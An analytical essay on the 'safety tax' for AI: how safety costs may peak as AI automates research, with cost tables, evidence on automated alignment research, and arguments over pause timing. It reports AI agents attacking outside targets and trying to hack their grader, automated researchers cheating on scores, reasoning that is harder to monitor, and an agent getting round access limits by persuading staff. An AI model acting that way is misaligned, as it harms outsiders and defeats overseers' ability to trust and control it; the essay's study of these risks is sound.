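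Certified software offers some support for this approach. GAO noted that if a few parts of a product perform all its security functions, evaluators may be able to examine only those parts, which lowers the cost. But this works only if the rest of the product can't bypass those parts. For example, an AI agent without access to a database might still persuade an authorised employee to change it.

A commenter on Gooen's essay asked what the "top" tasks were the top of, and pointed out that AI companies already run automatic checks for dangerous use on every request and watch their most capable models more closely than weaker ones. Gooen replied that those checks mostly block obviously harmful requests, while he has in mind legitimate work where a mistake would be very serious, such as managing a database for a nuclear weapons programme. A system that refuses harmful requests may still be too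 unreliable for that work.

Gooen accepts that the approach would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect it to be. Risk could be spread this way if a system did harm through thousands of small steps that each looked harmless. Developers would then have to watch long sequences of actions, and the share of work that needs expensive checks could become large.

Safety rules may also slow work they were not meant to cover. According to Touran, workers on ordinary construction sites could make small changes to cables on the spot, while workers at nuclear plants had to send each change back to an engineer for new drawings, review and inspection. The rule concerned a small part of the plant, but other work may have had to wait until the changes were approved. An AI company could face the same problem if it requires a slow, expensive system to approve every change to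 its most advanced models. Even if the checks used little compute, they might hold up everyone whose work depends on those models.

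## When would the cost peak for AI?

Unlike a boiler, an AI system can do research, so each generation can change what it costs to make the next one safe. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt uses his general argument for a peak to ask where it would fall for AI. He thinks the most dangerous period probably comes when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning that it outperforms the best people but not yet by an enormous margin.

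### A technology that works on itself

AI can automate capability research, safety research, and perhaps some of the work of getting people to cooperate. Automating capability research leaves less time to prepare for each new system, while automating safety research makes that preparation cheaper. Using AI to help with cooperation, such as by checking whether rivals keep an agreement, doesn't reduce the safety investment needed to stay within a risk limit, but it may make developers more willing to pay for it. Cotton-Barratt concludes that speeding up the helpful uses of early systems could make later ones much safer.

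Suppose that staying within a risk limit always takes 10 units of safety work for every 100 units of capability work, where a unit is the work a dollar buys from researchers without AI. If AI makes capability research a times as productive, $100 of capability spending buys 100a units of capability work, which require 10a units of safety work. If AI makes safety research s times as productive, that safety work costs 10a/s dollars.

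| Capability speed-up a | Safety speed-up s | Safety dollars per $100 of capability spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 |
| 30 | 3 | 100 |
| 100 | 80 | 12.5 |

The number of units of work required stays the same, but the cost in dollars rises tenfold and then falls most of the way back. If safety research speeds up first, the cost falls first and then rises. When a is 2 and s is 10, safety costs only $2.

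Equal speed-ups would keep the dollar cost at 10, but safety research in which each step has to wait for the one before would still fall behind.

### The case for a peak beyond human level

Cotton-Barratt argues that early human-level systems have few routes to an existential catastrophe, because they face much the same obstacles as a person who wants to do enormous harm, including everyone who would try to stop them. The tax needed to prevent such a catastrophe should therefore still be fairly low at that level.

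However, human-level software doesn't have to act like one person. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Large numbers of agents can also go wrong together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

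Damage on that scale would not be an existential catastrophe, so Amodei's fear is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's claim. But the position of the peak depends on which disaster the risk limit covers. A limit on disasters that cost hundreds of billions could become expensive to meet well before a limit on extinction does.

At the other end of the curve, Cotton-Barratt expects mature technology to allow minds that are safe by construction. Engineers would understand such a mind well enough to build it with the properties they want, rather than training a system and then searching it for dangerous habits. Keeping it safe would then take little more than following a known design.

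Nobody has shown that such a design exists. Safety may remain an ongoing problem, with a tax that rises and then levels off without falling. Even if a safe design exists, it might be less capable than an unsafe one, and competing developers would then still be tempted to abandon it. Cotton-Barratt's argument about maturity also doesn't establish when safe designs would arrive. If they arrive long after AI has become vastly superhuman, the tax could keep rising far beyond the range he considers.

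A change of design could also make much of what developers have invested in safety useless, and there is a specific reason to expect this around the point where AI overtakes people. In 2023 Leike and his OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing alignment techniques rely on people's ability to supervise AI. They expected those techniques to fail for systems much smarter than their supervisors, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. If they are right, part of the running total S would no longer provide protection just as the danger grows, which supports a peak roughly where Cotton-Barratt suggests. But later changes of design could do the same, so the first peak might not be the highest.

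He expects automation to be most uneven in the middle of the range. There, AI may already do most of the work of making systems more capable while people still do much of the work of making them safe, as in the second and third rows of the table. This part of the case is easier to check than the other two because the automation of research has already begun.

### Which research does AI take over first?

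Capability research tends to have clearer metrics than safety research. An agent can change a training method, run it, check whether the model's test scores improve, and repeat this thousands of times without human judgment. Safety researchers often have no such score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although researchers can measure particular failures, such as deception or flattery.

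Cotton-Barratt expects the advantage of capability research to fade as AI gets better at work that depends on judgement. His more recent essay, *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), suggests that it may fade at different times for different kinds of safety work. He distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments; conceptual research, which tries to work out what people should aim for and how to measure it; and direct alignment work, which makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by preparing its training data. He finds empirical research the most obvious fit for present systems. The three kinds also differ in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI could do if people trusted it with the work.

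A single slow part can limit how fast safety research goes overall. Suppose conceptual work takes 30 percent of safety researchers' time and AI can't yet help with it. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, the research still takes 30.7 percent of the original time, so it is only 3.3 times as fast. If AI later makes the conceptual part 10 times as fast, the research becomes 27 times as fast as it was originally. The gap between capability and safety could therefore stay wide for a long time and then close quickly.

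Capability research has slow parts too. Large training runs take months, and there is no ready measure of how good an idea for a new design is. If those parts are as hard to automate as conceptual safety work, the middle rows of the table overstate the imbalance.

AI companies are counting on automated safety research anyway. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that the companies fear humanity will otherwise be "left in the dust". Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes to start with the easier task of building a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers and that they trust to do it well. The safety tax would then include the cost of establishing that the model deserves this trust, as well as the cost of the research.

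### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates the company's research tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and hadn't reached AL5 in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of letting AI systems rate AI-generated work.

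The 26 percent covers all of the company's AI research, so it doesn't show whether capability is ahead of safety. A second pair of figures gives some indication. In one week of July, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. If the total for AI research includes the AI-driven compute, the AI-driven share of safety compute was about 2.1 times that of capability compute.

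The AI-driven share of capability research probably looks small because large training runs use a great deal of compute, whoever designs them. The figures therefore may not contradict the idea that AI takes over capability research first. Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research needs a lot of human time and little compute. The figures also cover only one company in one week, and they measure the compute it used rather than the amount needed to meet any risk limit.

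*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides better evidence that AI can do useful safety work. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one kind of failure to reduce, such as deception, flattery or invented facts. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again. The scores included tests of general ability, so an agent couldn't succeed simply by making the model worse at everything.

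Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods improved the model's behaviour for all ten kinds of failure, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Its work closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, while Anthropic's full process closed 72 percent for the commercial version.

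Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for the same tests, and the best automated methods beat theirs. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues themselves point out. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise a proposal after submitting it, while the agents had up to 48 hours, tried many versions and kept the best.

The difference in price is still large. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* puts an agent's use of the language model at about $4 an hour and a human researcher at $150. At those rates, a 48-hour run costs about $190, not counting the training hardware, and six hours of a researcher's time costs $900. If all safety work became this much cheaper, s in the earlier formula would rise greatly.

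But the experiment covers only safety research that has clear scores. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure and left out tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing a system whose work people can't judge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people may miss their errors. Even with objective scores, a later check found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, for example by repeating a method until chance gave it a good result. The paper's title in August claimed that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but the title now refers only to well-characterised ones.

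The tasks left out of the experiment are likely to matter most if systems become somewhat smarter than the people who supervise them. So the experiment is good evidence that AI can lower the cost of fixing known failures in present models, but weak evidence about the cost at the level of power where Cotton-Barratt expects it to peak.

OpenAI reported a change in the other direction in September 2026, saying that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. If monitoring written reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard, developers have to pay for a replacement or accept more risk, and the required tax goes up. But the report comes from the developer and covers one safeguard in one model. It doesn't show how much a replacement would cost or whether the next model's reasoning will be easier or harder to monitor.

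To find a peak, researchers would need to know how much safety investment it takes to meet the same risk limit at several levels of capability, including some that nobody has reached. The index measures who does the research, the experiment measures progress on known failures, and OpenAI's report covers the strength of one safeguard, but none of them includes a probability of disaster.

### The best time for a delay

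If safety research is much more productive at some stages than at others, a month of delay is worth more at the more productive stages. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom places the most productive stage just after developers have built a system capable enough to be called artificial general intelligence (AGI) and before they deploy it widely.

He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, better medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

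(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any P below about 97 percent. Many people would reject such a gamble, and Bostrom also considers versions in which extra years count for less the longer someone already expects to live.

When developers can wait, the question is whether another year of safety work lowers the risk by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. On his simplest assumptions, it does so as long as P falls each year by more than

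0.025 × (1 − P) − 0.0007

Here 0.025 is one death per 40 person-years and 0.0007 is one per 1,400. If P is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

Bostrom expects it to fall much faster than that at first. Before AGI, researchers have to guess which designs will matter. Afterwards they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work, which produces what he calls a "safety windfall". He suggests that progress might be very rapid for weeks to months, then fast for about a year, before slowing to its earlier pace and finally to a crawl.

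The next table uses a simple version of this pattern, in which waiting halves the risk in the first three months, halves it again over the following year and then lowers it by 10 percent a year. The last column shows the pause needed to meet a fixed risk limit of 1 percent.

| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause for life expectancy | Risk at launch | Pause needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
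| 4% | 3 months | 2% | 15 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 5% | 17 years |
| 80% | 23 months | 19% | 30 years |

Most of the benefit of a pause comes early, so the best pause is short even when the danger is great. A strict limit on risk leads to a completely different answer unless the risk is already low. Someone who also gives weight to future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work, would move towards the last column.

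He also finds that in some cases developers should hurry towards AGI to reach the windfall sooner. The mathematician Olle Häggström sees the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A weakness of the model is that it assumes the catastrophe happens at launch, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders while still under evaluation. If a system is dangerous to study, the windfall carries its own risk, and it may be safer to make more progress on weaker systems first.

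Test results can make a flexible plan better than a fixed pause. In one of Bostrom's models, the developer begins with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average estimate is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent, so even a crude test can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones. The test is almost useless for finer distinctions, because systems with risks of 10 and 20 percent pass 90 and 80 percent of the time, respectively.

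Amodei agrees that researchers need the right systems to study, but he thinks they already have them. He sees little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that present models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses for the time, including more careful operations, more testing, and research into what happens inside a model.

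Amodei would slow down before the critical systems exist, while Bostrom would often slow down just after they are built. In Gan's model, an early pause is usually better because the knowledge gained then protects every later system. Bostrom's answer depends on how much more researchers can learn from the finished system than from its predecessors, which he assumes rather than measures. Amodei's depends on how well lessons from present models apply to later ones.

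In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He proposes that for the first 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company should not be allowed to use it to improve the next generation. This rule would directly affect *a* in the earlier formula. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would take the lead.

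Such a rule would probably cause a shorter delay than he originally wanted. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The proposed rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait, if continued, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

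The deeper disagreement is about how much safety people should want. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting them that low will take many years of slower progress, even with AI's help, and will probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones.
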